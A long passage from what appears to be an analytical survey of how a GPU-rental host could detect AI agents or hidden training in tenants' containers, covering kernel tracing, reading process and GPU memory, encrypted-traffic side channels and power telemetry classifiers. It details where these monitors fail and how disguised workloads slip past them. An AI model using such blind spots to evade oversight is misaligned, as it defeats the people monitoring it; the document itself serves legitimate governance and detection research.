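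The researchers built these tools for people watching agents they run themselves, but a marketplace host also has the root access that the tools need and a kernel that the watched program doesn't control. The tools don't need the program's cooperation. A host who doesn't know which process is the agent could start from the container's first process and follow all its descendants.

Unlike an owner, however, the host doesn't know in advance that the program is an agent or what its task is. AgentSight's second model recognised the staged attack by comparing the agent's actions with its goal, which a host would have to work out from captured prompts. The host would first have to find out whether the container held an agent at all, and none of the three papers tests this. AgentLoupe comes closest, because it recognises conversations with a model by looking for phrases that appear near the start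 of messages in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. But any program using those formats would match, including a customer-service chatbot.

Encryption libraries are another obstacle. A container brings its own copy of the library, some programs have the encryption code built in, and others use a library with different functions. Bao and colleagues adapt AgentLoupe to a new agent program by attaching the probe to the right function. An owner can do this once for a program they know, while a host would have to do it for whatever each tenant ran. A probe in the wrong place records nothing, and the host could easily conclude that the program had sent nothing.

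The amount of data is also a problem. One short attack produced 521 events, and a busy machine with several tenants would produce far more, nearly all from harmless work. A host could pass the traces to a second language model, as AgentSight does, but would have to pay for it. If an outside company ran that model, the host would also be sending it tenants' private conversations, which is hard to reconcile with the data agreements that Vast.ai's hosts accept.

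A data centre could probably employ someone to install research software, keep it working as agent programs change, and interpret the results, but a person renting out a gaming computer is much less likely to do this. The tools also work only if the container shares the host's kernel. A program in a virtual machine makes its system calls to the virtual machine's own kernel, so the host's probes don't see them.

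### Reading main memory

A host can also read a program's data directly from memory. Each process's directory under /proc has a file called mem, through which a sufficiently privileged user can read the process's memory, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_mem(5)* (2025). The process keeps running while its memory is read.

According to *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, if someone types a prompt straight into a language model program that doesn't log it, a copy of the memory may be the only way to recover the prompt. The copy usually has to be made before the process ends.

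Prompts can stay in a server's memory after they are no longer needed. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) put a unique random marker in a prompt, let the model answer, and then searched the server's memory for the marker. They found readable copies left over from processing the request. The software makes a new copy when it unpacks a request and another when it reformats the text for the model, and the old copies can remain after the answer is finished. Adding a step to wipe them removed much, but not all, of the text. The tests used four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on software that people run on their own computers.

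Ibrahim and colleagues considered a snooping program that had no special privileges and ran under the same user account as the model server. Root on the host has at least as much access. But the researchers had an easier search than a host operator would, because they knew exactly which marker to look for. An operator would have to find unknown prompts among gigabytes of program code, error messages and other text. Requests to chat models do have standard field names that an operator could search for.

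A host can therefore find information in memory that the image of a model server leaves out. In arrangement (c), the agent's requests normally contain its instructions, its list of tools and the results of earlier tool calls, and the server has to hold all of this as text before the model can process it. A host who found such a request would have good evidence that an agent was using the model, but the request might not show whether a person was checking each step.

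### Reading GPU memory

The mem file doesn't include the GPU's own memory. CRIU is an open-source tool that saves a running program so it can resume later. CRIU's *GPU Checkpointing* explains that GPU memory lies outside a process's normal address space. CRIU needs help from the GPU's manufacturer to save that memory.

NVIDIA's driver provides that help on Linux. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing*, a program can select a process by its number and have the driver copy that process's GPU memory into main memory. The driver first locks the process so that it can't give the GPU new work. Once work already under way finishes, the driver copies the memory and the process releases the GPU. Restoring the process reverses these steps. NVIDIA designed the feature for pausing and resuming jobs, but once the copy is in main memory, root can read it like any other data.

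*CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková et al., 2025) used this to save whole containers. One test saved a job that was training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and using 54 GB of memory on an NVIDIA H100. Saving took 77 seconds and restoring took 39. Across the models tested, GPU memory made up 82% to 97% of the saved data, so a copy of main memory alone would have left out most of the job's data.

A tenant could well notice a training job stopping for two minutes. Smaller jobs pause for less time. Finn put a process with about 8.4 GB of GPU memory through the full cycle in 4.5 seconds on a gaming GPU, and in 1.2 seconds after some tuning. When Stoyanov and colleagues wrote, the method couldn't handle jobs that used NCCL, the NVIDIA library that many multi-GPU training programs rely on, although they expected a later driver to support it. They also used the container system Podman, so a Vast.ai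 host, whose machine runs Docker, couldn't assume the same procedure would work.

Finn also showed what a copy of GPU memory looks like. The test program kept a single number on the GPU and added one to it whenever a message arrived. After Finn paused the program, its ordinary memory grew by about 400 MB and contained the number, on a page otherwise filled with zeros. Finn changed the number to 424242 and restored the program, which answered the next message with 424243. Anyone who can do this can alter a tenant's GPU data as well as read it.

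But Finn knew what the program did and roughly what its number should be. A host with 54 GB from an unfamiliar job has billions of unlabeled numbers. Some are weights, some are intermediate results, and some are tokens, the numbered pieces of words that language models use to handle text. Tokens can't be turned back into text without the model's vocabulary. The program that allocated the memory keeps track of what is where, but a raw copy doesn't include that record.

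An expert can recover much of this. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out that AI software stores weights in large, regular blocks and reads them in a predictable order. Citing earlier attacks, they argue that raw memory is enough to work out a model's layers and the values of its weights. An expert can also recover prompts from the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for each token of the conversation while the model generates text. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes ways to do this using the cache and the model's weights, and a host who copied the GPU's memory would normally have both.

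The host usually also has the software needed to interpret the data, since the program and the model's vocabulary are in the container's files. The host then needs only the expertise and time to use them. A host who only wants to know what a tenant is doing has little reason to analyze GPU memory, because the same prompt was in main memory as plain text before the model processed it.

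## What network traffic shows when its content is encrypted

All of a container's network traffic passes through the host's machine. Encryption hides what the container sends and receives, but the host can still see where the data goes, how much there is and when it moves. The host can use this to get a general idea of what the container is doing, which takes less skill than copying and interpreting the tenant's memory and doesn't require opening the tenant's files.

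### Packets and flow records

A container normally has its own virtual network interface, and the host's kernel passes packets between that interface and the machine's network card. Root on the host can record these packets with a standard tool such as tcpdump. Each packet has a readable header with the addresses and port numbers of both ends. The recording also shows each packet's size, direction and time.

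Recording every packet takes a lot of disk space, so network operators often keep flow records instead. A flow record gives one connection's two addresses and ports, its start and end times, and the number of bytes sent each way. One might show that a container connected to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, at an address beginning 160.79.104, sent 60 KB, received 4 KB and disconnected after 12 seconds. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists this range among the fixed addresses where the company receives connections to its Claude models. The host could conclude from the address alone that the container was using an Anthropic service.

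By default, Linux counts the bytes on each interface and keeps a table of current connections, but it drops each connection soon after it ends. A host who wants a history has to turn on flow recording or packet capture.

Hosts can learn more about a connection than most people who watch networks. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of how companies could find unapproved AI agents on employees' laptops, Canale and Soulis (2026) point out that someone watching a company's network sees a connection to a model service but not the program that opened it. A marketplace host can look up the program in the process list and tell tenants apart by their network interfaces.

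### Name lookups and server names

Many websites can share one address, so the host also needs the name of the site. A program that opens an encrypted connection usually reveals the name twice:

1. The program looks up the name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. Traditional lookups are unencrypted. In a Kubernetes cluster they normally go through a lookup server inside the cluster, which doesn't usually log them.
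2. The program connects to the address and sends a message called the Client Hello, which opens the TLS connection. It includes the site's name, so that a server with many sites knows which one the program wants. This name is traditionally readable too.
3. The two ends agree on keys and encrypt the data that follows.

The Client Hello also lists the encryption methods the program supports. The list varies between software libraries, and Canale and Soulis mention two techniques, JA3 and JA4, that turn it into a fingerprint. A fingerprint might distinguish a web browser from a Python script, but it wouldn't tell an agent from the many other Python scripts that use the same library.

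Several developments make the name harder to see:

- Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the server name. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026), in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, describe how a program encrypts the message with a public key belonging to the server. ECH became a proposed internet standard in March 2026. It doesn't hide the destination address, and it does little good if the program has just looked up the same name unencrypted.
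- A content-delivery network (CDN) carries traffic for many unrelated websites on shared servers. The address then identifies only the CDN. If the lookup and the server name are both encrypted as well, the host may be unable to tell a model service from an online shop.
- A relay forwards requests to another service, so the host sees only the connection to the relay. Some relays are well known, such as OpenRouter, which resells access to hundreds of models. Others are private servers with names that mean nothing to an outsider.

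ECH would do little to hide a direct connection to Anthropic, because the IP address would still reveal the destination. A relay would hide the destination from anyone who could see only the traffic. In an ordinary container, though, root on the host can find it in other ways. Canale and Soulis note that most agent programs let users set the route to a model with an environment variable, which the host can usually read. If the relay is in the same container, the host can also watch its outgoing connections. The final destination is hidden from the host only when the relay is on someone else's machine.

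### Traffic from training jobs and agents

The three agent arrangements produce different traffic from one another, and usually from a training job as well.

| Job | At the start | Afterwards | Other work with similar traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A large download of data, and often of a model | Little outside contact | Other long computations |
| (a) Agent and model in the container | A large download of a model | Only the connections that the agent's tools make | Web crawlers, software builds |
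| (b) Agent in the container, model elsewhere | A fairly small download of the agent program | Repeated calls to a model service, plus the tools' connections | Chatbots, translation programs |
| (c) Model in the container, agent elsewhere | A large download of a model | Incoming requests and outgoing replies | Any other model server |

A tenant training an existing eight-billion-parameter model on new examples can download the model in a little over two minutes on a one-gigabit connection, since it takes up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. The GPU can then work for days on data already on the disk. During that time, the container may send progress figures to a monitoring website and occasionally upload a copy of the model, but training requires little other network traffic.

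Some training jobs produce much more traffic. A job whose data doesn't fit on the disk may keep downloading it throughout the run. A job spread over several machines exchanges large amounts of data between them, though usually among the same few addresses.

**Agent and model together.** Arrangement (a) can begin with the same download as a training job. After that, the model's requests and replies stay on the machine, so only the agent's tools produce outside traffic. Apart from occasional package installs, a coding agent that works on files already in the container may connect to outside servers about as rarely as a training job does.

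A research agent is easier to notice. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that people run on their own machines to research questions on the web. GPT Researcher, an open-source agent, visited an average of 65 to 78 domains per question, depending on the question set. The researchers gave a language model the list of domains, with timing and data sizes, and asked it to guess the original question.

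With five worked examples, GPT-4o's guesses scored 0.77 out of 1 for matching the purpose of the question and 0.52 for matching its specific subject. With no examples, they still scored 0.67 for purpose, so a host could try this without first collecting any data. The scores are rough because another language model awarded them and each set had only 20 test questions. Most of the lists also came from the agents' own logs rather than from captured packets, which include advertisements and other clutter. Jeong and colleagues assume that lookups and server names are readable and that the user has no VPN.

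One argument for identifying an AI agent by its traffic is that a quick burst of visits to dozens of related sites doesn't look like a person browsing. That's plausible, but few tenants rent a GPU to browse the web, so the host would have to distinguish the agent from other software that visits many sites, such as a crawler collecting pages for a training set. An agent that does all its searching through one search service may also contact very few sites itself.

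**Agent with a remote model.** In arrangement (b), the agent sends the model service a request on each turn of its loop. The requests tend to grow as the task goes on, because they usually include the conversation so far. A host might therefore repeatedly see a large request, a smaller reply and a gap of a few seconds while a tool runs, with each request slightly larger than the last.

A chatbot with a single user has longer and more irregular gaps, because a person has to read each answer and type the next question. A program that translates documents may have almost no gaps. But a chatbot with hundreds of users makes calls constantly, and an agent that needs someone's approval may wait for hours. Canale and Soulis suggest that a detector could look for commands that start just after a model's reply ends. They leave testing this to future work, so their results don't show how well it would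 separate agents from ordinary automation.

Repeated calls to a known model service are good evidence that a program in the container is using a language model. They don't show whether the program acts on the replies or just displays them.

**Model serving an agent elsewhere.** In arrangement (c), the connections come from outside. The host can see the callers' addresses, but an address may belong to a relay, a cloud server or the marketplace's own equipment. A relay may combine requests from hundreds of people and several agents, making them look like one very busy customer. Requests that arrive every few seconds all night suggest that software is sending them, but that software may be summarising a company's old documents rather than running an agent.

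If the tenant doesn't encrypt the connection, as in Osuri's Ollama demonstration, the host can simply read the requests.

Incoming connections can also reveal an agent's tools. Anthropic lists the IP addresses its servers use to contact outside servers, for example when a Claude model uses a tool that someone else hosts. A container that receives connections from these addresses is quite possibly providing such a tool. The host's machine would then be running one of the agent's tools, but not its model or main program.

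### What packet sizes and timing reveal

Flow records give the total size of a connection, but a packet capture shows how the data arrived. This matters for language models because many services stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS encrypts each piece without hiding its length. As McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain, the size of an encrypted piece is:

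size of encrypted data = size of original data + a small constant

An observer can estimate the length of each piece of a model's output and measure the time between pieces. Both vary with the model and the text it is generating.

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one sensitive subject. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the encrypted replies, setting aside 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

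The main measure combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the subject, with recall, the share of conversations about the subject that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 100%. According to the paper's text, scores were above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but its full results show 13 at 98% or more and 17 above 97%. The lowest score was 71.2%.

The researchers also estimated how the classifier would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, it could still find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. For GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, however, a seemingly good score of 90.1% corresponded to a precision of 1.1%. The classifier would raise about 90 false alarms for every correct one, even when it had to find only 5% of the target conversations. A host looking for a rare kind of tenant would have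 the same problem.

McDonald and Bar Or collected their data before OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced defences in the second half of 2025. One such defence adds random data to each piece of the reply. In a test, it lowered the score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. The researchers think this probably removes the practical risk from current techniques, so a host today probably wouldn't get the original results from those companies' services.

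**Identifying a model.** Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models on their own server, sending each of 60 prompts to each model 100 times. A classifier identified the model from packet sizes, directions and times alone with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates for the ten models). Guessing would give 10%. A more detailed analysis, with one recording for each combination of model and prompt, gave 95.7%.

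The most useful clues were bursts, meaning runs of packets in the same direction. Measurements of bursts gave 94.2% accuracy on their own, while total volume and direction gave 30.2%. A host who kept only flow records would have little more than the totals and would lose most of the information.

The classifier still scored 92.2% with 20 models. Its score fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when the researchers changed the wording around the prompts after training it. Real tenants' prompts would differ from a host's training examples at least as much.

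**Identifying a task.** Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including coding, research and contract analysis. All the agents used the same small Llama model. The classifier's only input was the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model, which is what a host in arrangement (c) would see.

The abstract reports an accuracy of up to 90.7% for identifying the kind of task. The main results are 85.3% for teams whose members all communicate directly and 86.0% for teams with a central planner. With traffic from just one agent, accuracy was still 66.5% and 78%. But when the researchers trained the classifier on one form of team and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to 52%, because the classifier had partly learned how the teams were organised instead of what they were doing.

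*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system built to identify which agent a person is using. The researchers used an automated browser to send varied prompts to 50 popular custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with special instructions and tools, and kept 7,311 recordings of the traffic. AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 time slices, counts the packets and bytes going each way in each slice, and gives the counts to a neural network.

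AgentPrint identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. This result includes traffic to other websites that the browser contacted during the conversation. With only the traffic to ChatGPT, the score was 0.824. AgentPrint could also recognise types of behaviour, such as making an image or calling an outside service, with an F1 of 0.924 according to the paper's main text and 0.889 according to its appendix.

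### From known candidates to unknown tenants

These results show that encrypted traffic contains a lot of information, but the researchers had an easier problem than a marketplace host does in several ways. First, they had labelled examples of everything the classifier had to recognise. A host may not, because its tenants can run any program, including new ones they wrote themselves.

AgentPrint's F1 fell only slightly, to 0.848, when the researchers added recordings of unfamiliar agents (GPTs outside the original 50). But these 428 recordings made up only about 6% of the total. On a marketplace, unfamiliar programs could easily outnumber familiar ones.

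*Known By Their Actions* (2026) tests whether a website can identify the model controlling a visiting browser agent from what the agent does on the page. Among known models, one of the easiest to identify scored 96.1%. Recognising that an agent was using an unknown model was much harder: most agents scored above about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models that were easiest to identify when known weren't the easiest to recognise as unknown. A website can also observe the agent's actions directly, which a host with only encrypted packets can't do.

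The studies also don't test whether traffic comes from an agent or from some other program, which is what the host wants to know. Whisper Leak looks for a topic, the benchmark looks for a model or a kind of agent task, and AgentPrint looks for a particular GPT. Zhang and colleagues excluded GPTs that used no special tools and discarded short text-only conversations, which removed many of the cases most like an ordinary chatbot. In the benchmark's task test, every recording came from agents, so the test can't show how often the classifier would wrongly flag a harmless chatbot or training job.

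It also matters which connection the researchers recorded:

| Study | Connection recorded | When a GPU host would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper Leak | A program to a commercial model service | Arrangement (b) |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Users or agents to a model on the researchers' server | Arrangement (c) |
| AgentPrint | A person's browser to ChatGPT | Only something similar, if people used an agent in the container through a web page |
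| Jeong and colleagues | A research agent to the websites it visits | Arrangements (a) and (b) |

AgentPrint's setting is the least like a host's. OpenAI runs the GPTs' tools on its own servers, so the researchers saw the effects of a tool only as delays and changes in the traffic to the browser. If the agent ran in a container, the host would see the tools' own connections and might well do better. In arrangement (c), the host of an ordinary container does not need to infer the model from packet timing, because the model's files are on the disk.

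Real traffic is also messier than the traffic in these studies. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer knows where each exchange starts and ends, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the user talks to one agent at a time and does no unrelated browsing. A container might run an agent, a model server and a large download at once. If several programs sent their requests through one encrypted connection to a relay, the host would have trouble working out which packets belonged together.

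A host could avoid some of these problems by running popular agents, model servers and training jobs on its own machines, recording their traffic and training a classifier to tell them apart. This might work quite well for popular programs with their usual settings. The host would have to record new traffic and retrain the classifier as the programs changed, and would still need a large sample of harmless tenants to measure how often the classifier was wrong.

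Even an accurate classifier of this kind would detect agents in general, most of which presumably have someone in charge. Long pauses before an agent's next step might mean that a person is approving its actions, but slow tools also cause pauses. An agent that never pauses may still be working through a list of tasks from its owner.

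## How GPU and power readings separate training, inference and mining

Besides monitoring the network traffic that enters and leaves a container, a host can use the GPU's sensors to see how hard it is working. NVIDIA's management library, NVML, reports the sensor readings, and the host can print them with nvidia-smi, a command that comes with NVIDIA's driver. Collecting them doesn't involve opening files or copying messages, so even a host who has promised not to look inside a container can probably do it. The command shows only current values by default, so a host who wants a history has to save them.

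### The nine counters

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine NVML counters to recognise training. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 has them, and reading them doesn't measurably slow the tenant's job.

| Counter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | The share of recent time in which the GPU was running anything |
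| Memory utilisation | The share of recent time in which the GPU was reading or writing its own memory |
| Memory used | How much of the GPU's memory programs have reserved |
| Power draw | The electrical power the GPU is using, in watts |
| Temperature | How hot the chip is |
| SM clock | The speed of the GPU's processing units, called streaming multiprocessors |
| Memory clock | The speed of the GPU's memory |
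| PCIe transmit | How fast data is leaving the GPU for the rest of the computer |
| PCIe receive | How fast data is reaching the GPU from the rest of the computer |

A GPU utilisation of 100% means that the GPU was always running something, though some of its processing units may have been idle. Memory utilisation measures how much of the time the memory is being read or written, not how full it is. A model server may therefore keep 40 GB of weights in GPU memory between requests while both percentages are at zero.

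The counters measure a whole GPU, not a single program. This matters little on Vast.ai, where two tenants never share a GPU at the same time. The host can read the counters only if its own driver controls the GPU, which may not be the case if the tenant rents a virtual machine.

### Why training leaves a mark

Inference runs only a forward pass, in which the model turns its input into an output. Training follows this with a backward pass, which calculates how a change in each weight would affect the error in the output. An optimiser then updates the weights.

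Training runs a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Inference runs only the forward pass, so a training job uses about three times as much energy to process the same text with the same model. Rahman and Tajdari argue that tenants can't avoid this difference. A tenant can spread the energy use over a longer time or train less, but can't train the model without the backward pass.

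That is a good reason to expect training to be hard to hide, but a host can't use it directly to identify training, because the counters measure power, not the number of tokens processed. An inference server that processes three times as much text as the training job can use as much energy.

The energy needed for one operation also varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power like this:

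power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip is multiplying and its voltage. Many low-energy operations can therefore draw the same power as a few high-energy ones. The researchers calculated how much undeclared computation an inspector with only a power meter could not rule out. For NVIDIA's A100 GPU, the worst case was 1.16 times the most computation the machine could have done in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the undeclared work may use a faster format. It fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions they considered, which include letting the inspector rerun the declared work. Marketplace tenants normally don't declare their work, so a host has even less to compare the power reading with.

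Changes in power over time are more useful. When many GPUs train one model together, they all compute at the same time, then exchange results before starting the next step, and they draw less power during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second, with computing taking up 55% to 80% of each cycle and power dropping by about 30% during the exchange.

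A single GPU has no other GPUs to wait for, so most of that rhythm disappears. On one A100 drawing about 370 W, the same researchers found that the training cycle changed the power by only a few watts, or about 0.4%. The optimiser's update remains visible. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found it to be the most recognisable part of training. They expect memory speed to limit the update, which appears as a brief dip in power.

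During inference, a language model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer token by token, which mostly involves reading memory. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of an AMD GPU running the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Processing the prompt took about one second and generating the answer took a little over two, with clearly different power patterns. They concluded that no single figure, whether average, median or peak power, is enough to describe a job. When a server handles many users at once, their requests are at different stages, which tends to blur the pattern.

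Rahman and Tajdari found the same problem with another fixed measure, the amount of arithmetic a job does for each byte it moves from memory. They tested 286 non-training configurations on an NVIDIA H100, such as image classifiers run with different batch sizes. In 101 of them, or 35%, the ratio fell within the range for training. Telling workloads apart therefore requires tracking how the readings change as well as how high they are.

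### Rahman and Tajdari's experiment

The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, a large data-centre GPU. They recorded the nine counters once a second for about 117 GPU-hours in total.

| Kind of run | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | Image classifiers, language models, fine-tuning; 421 runs were disguised |
| Inference | 352 | Mostly language models, also speech recognition and image generation |
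| Other | 185 | 65 of scientific computing, 36 of mining, 36 of rendering or video, 34 with an idle GPU |

The method has three steps:

1. Cut the readings into windows, usually 30 seconds long.
2. Calculate 166 figures for each window. They include the average and spread of each counter, how closely a reading resembles the one a few seconds earlier, whether the power rises and falls regularly, and how fast memory use is growing.
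3. Give the figures to a random forest, a set of decision trees whose results the program combines. Each of the 400 trees sorts the window by a series of simple tests, such as whether the power varies by more than a certain amount.

The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly as training or not training. It found 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other windows. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 98.15%, when the windows were shortened to five seconds. It detected only 43% to 87% of the hardest disguised workloads, which were of a kind it hadn't seen before.

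The version the researchers propose for actual use works in two stages. One random forest uses all the figures to decide whether the job is AI work. If it is, a second decides between training and inference without using the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so that it doesn't learn what is normal for a particular GPU or model. The final decision therefore depends on the rhythm and shape of the readings, not on total energy, even though the energy argument is the main theoretical reason to expect training to stand out.

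The researchers also tested the classifier on GPU models left out of its training data. They trained it on eight models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each of the nine. Accuracy on undisguised work was 100% for eight models and above 99% for the B200. This shows that the classifier can work on a new card that a host buys, but it doesn't show that the classifier can handle new software, because many of the same programs ran on several GPUs.

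A separate test is closer to a host's situation. The researchers left out one undisguised workload at a time, trained an early version of the classifier on the rest, and tested it on the missing one, with an average accuracy of 97.6%. The missing programs were still similar in kind to those used for training, but the result suggests that the classifier hadn't just memorised particular programs.

### Applying the results to a marketplace

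The experiment matches a marketplace host's position well in several ways. All the runs were on single machines with one to eight GPUs, including gaming cards. One adversary the researchers considered was a cloud tenant who, like a tenant in an ordinary container, controls the rented software but not the operating system or hardware.

The mix of jobs is less realistic. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they didn't test inference servers with many simultaneous users. This is a serious gap, because serving a chatbot or app to the public is an obvious reason to rent a GPU. They also left out data processing and predictive analytics. If tenants often ran such programs, a host's false-alarm rate could be well above 3%.

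Even a 3% false-alarm rate is high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at the measured rate, an inference server running all day would produce about 88 false alarms. Some programs resemble training more than others, so one tenant might trigger alarms repeatedly while another never did. A host could wait to draw a conclusion until most windows in an hour were classified as training. The researchers also suggest that a compute provider could require a higher probability before flagging a job, which would reduce false alarms but miss more training.

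A host building a classifier from scratch would need data from more than one machine. When Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on a single gaming card, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs was often below 50%. Pooling data from many GPU models solved this. They have published their classifier, so a host could start from that and add recordings of ordinary tenants.

The power readings seem accurate enough. On a desktop with an RTX 5080, the researchers compared NVML's figures with those from a household smart plug. For undisguised jobs, each additional watt that NVML reported corresponded to 0.97 W at the wall, and the rest of the computer drew about 76 W. Individual readings deviated from this relationship by tens of watts, as expected, because the plug also measures the power used by the processor, fans and disks.

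### Other ways to measure the work

Researchers have tried several other instruments, mostly to check on a data centre's owner rather than a tenant. A government that suspects a company of secretly training a model in its own data centre can't rely on NVML, because the company controls the computer that reports the readings and could falsify them. A marketplace host checking on a tenant doesn't have this problem, because it takes the readings itself, but anyone it reports the results to has to trust the host.

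**Profiling counters.** Programmers use profilers to find out why their code is slow. A GPU profiler records each small program that runs on the GPU in far more detail than NVML does. sept-usc's *Wave*, the code for a 2026 research system, uses NVIDIA's profiler Nsight Compute to check whether a language model is at least, or at most, as large as someone claims. A customer paying for a large model could use this to find out whether the provider had substituted a smaller one.

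Rahman and Tajdari report that the system identifies families of inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy but adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. A ten-minute job would take between 130 minutes and nine hours, which a tenant paying by the hour would notice. The accuracy can't be compared directly with the 98.2% for NVML, because distinguishing inference workloads from one another is a different task from recognising training.

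Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the cables supplying one NVIDIA H200 and measured the current ten million times a second, for five seconds per recording. They made 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI workload, including an idle GPU. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that weren't in its training data.

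Most of the useful information was in fluctuations slower than about 20,000 cycles a second, and keeping only one measurement in 256 hardly affected the result. The probe was therefore much faster than necessary, though even the reduced rate was nearly 40,000 measurements a second, compared with one a second for Rahman and Tajdari. Measuring so much faster than they did made five seconds of recording enough to catch most disguised training too. But all the data came from a single GPU, so it's unclear how well the classifier would work on another.

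Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a model only on permitted work, in this case inference and an idle GPU, and had it flag anything that looked different. Unlike most classifiers, the model needed no examples of the work it was meant to catch. With a similar current probe on an H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained forbidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

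This method needs no catalogue of suspicious programs, but someone has to record all the permitted work first. When Kimpson left readings from an idle GPU out of the recordings, the monitor signalled an alarm for 99.97% of idle time. Marketplace tenants can run whatever they like and often change programs, so nearly every new program would look like a violation. The method would suit a rental in which the tenant had agreed to run only one particular model.

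**Timing and memory tests.** *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where neither the computer nor the GPU can be trusted to report anything. It proposes sending the GPU puzzles and timing the answers. Some puzzles require a lot of arithmetic. Another requires data that should be in the GPU's own memory, and takes longer if the data has to come from elsewhere in the computer.

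A GPU takes longer to solve a computational puzzle when another program is using it. On an NVIDIA T4, solving a puzzle took longer with a small language model running alongside it, and longer still with a model that used 9 GB of memory. The delay is evidence that the GPU is busy, but a marketplace host can learn this from NVML without taking computing time away from the tenant.

Kimpson and colleagues looked for the once-a-second cycle of large training runs in a data centre's total power use, measured from outside its computers. Their program splits five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculates the strongest frequencies in each. It then searches for a strong frequency that persists from piece to piece, allowing for slow drift because real training runs speed up and slow down.

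The program detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. The researchers tested it on simulated power readings because companies keep measurements of whole data centres private. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers designed the simulated inference themselves and haven't checked it against recordings, so the false-alarm rate in a real data centre could be quite different.

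The meter has to take at least two readings a second. At one a second, detection fell to 33%, so the smart plug in Rahman and Tajdari's test would have been too slow even for a host with enough GPUs to produce a strong rhythm. The method also detects any steady cycle in the frequency range it searches, whatever the cause. A server processing a large batch of documents could produce one, and the A100's own power controller produces a slow oscillation in that range.

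| Study | What the method needs | Could an independent host use it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | NVIDIA's driver and the published classifier | Yes, after testing it on the host's usual jobs |
| sept-usc | A profiler that makes the job at least 13 times slower | Not on a paying tenant's job |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | A current probe, a fast recorder and access to the cables | Only with laboratory equipment and the skill to use it |
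| Kimpson | The same kind of equipment, plus recordings of all permitted work | Only if the tenant agrees to a fixed workload |
| Monfared and colleagues | Puzzles that share the GPU with the tenant's job | Perhaps, but NVML is simpler |
| Kimpson and colleagues | A fast power meter and many GPUs training together | No, because a few GPUs produce too weak a rhythm |

### From frontier training to small hosts

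Proposals about large clouds introduced the idea that whoever rents out computers should classify what runs on them. In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies keep records, verify what their customers are doing and sometimes enforce AI rules. The main concern was frontier training, the training of the largest and most capable models. A US executive order, in force from October 2023 until January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

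No small host could get near 10²⁶ operations. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number formats common in training, so a machine with eight of them would need about 1,270 years at full speed. Newer GPUs are several times faster, but a single machine would still be far too slow.

A cloud company can look for a frontier training run by its size, with one customer using thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, heavy traffic between machines, and power rising and falling in step. A host with four GPUs sees none of this. Training on such a machine is much more likely to be a student's project, or a company adapting an existing model to its own documents. The classifier may correctly label it as training, but that alone gives the host no reason for concern.

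Small hosts could still matter if a tenant split a large training job among many providers to stay below a reporting limit. Rahman and Tajdari point out that detecting this would depend on each provider's ability to recognise training on its own GPUs. Someone would also have to combine the providers' reports, because each host would see only an ordinary small job.

### Mining as the older problem

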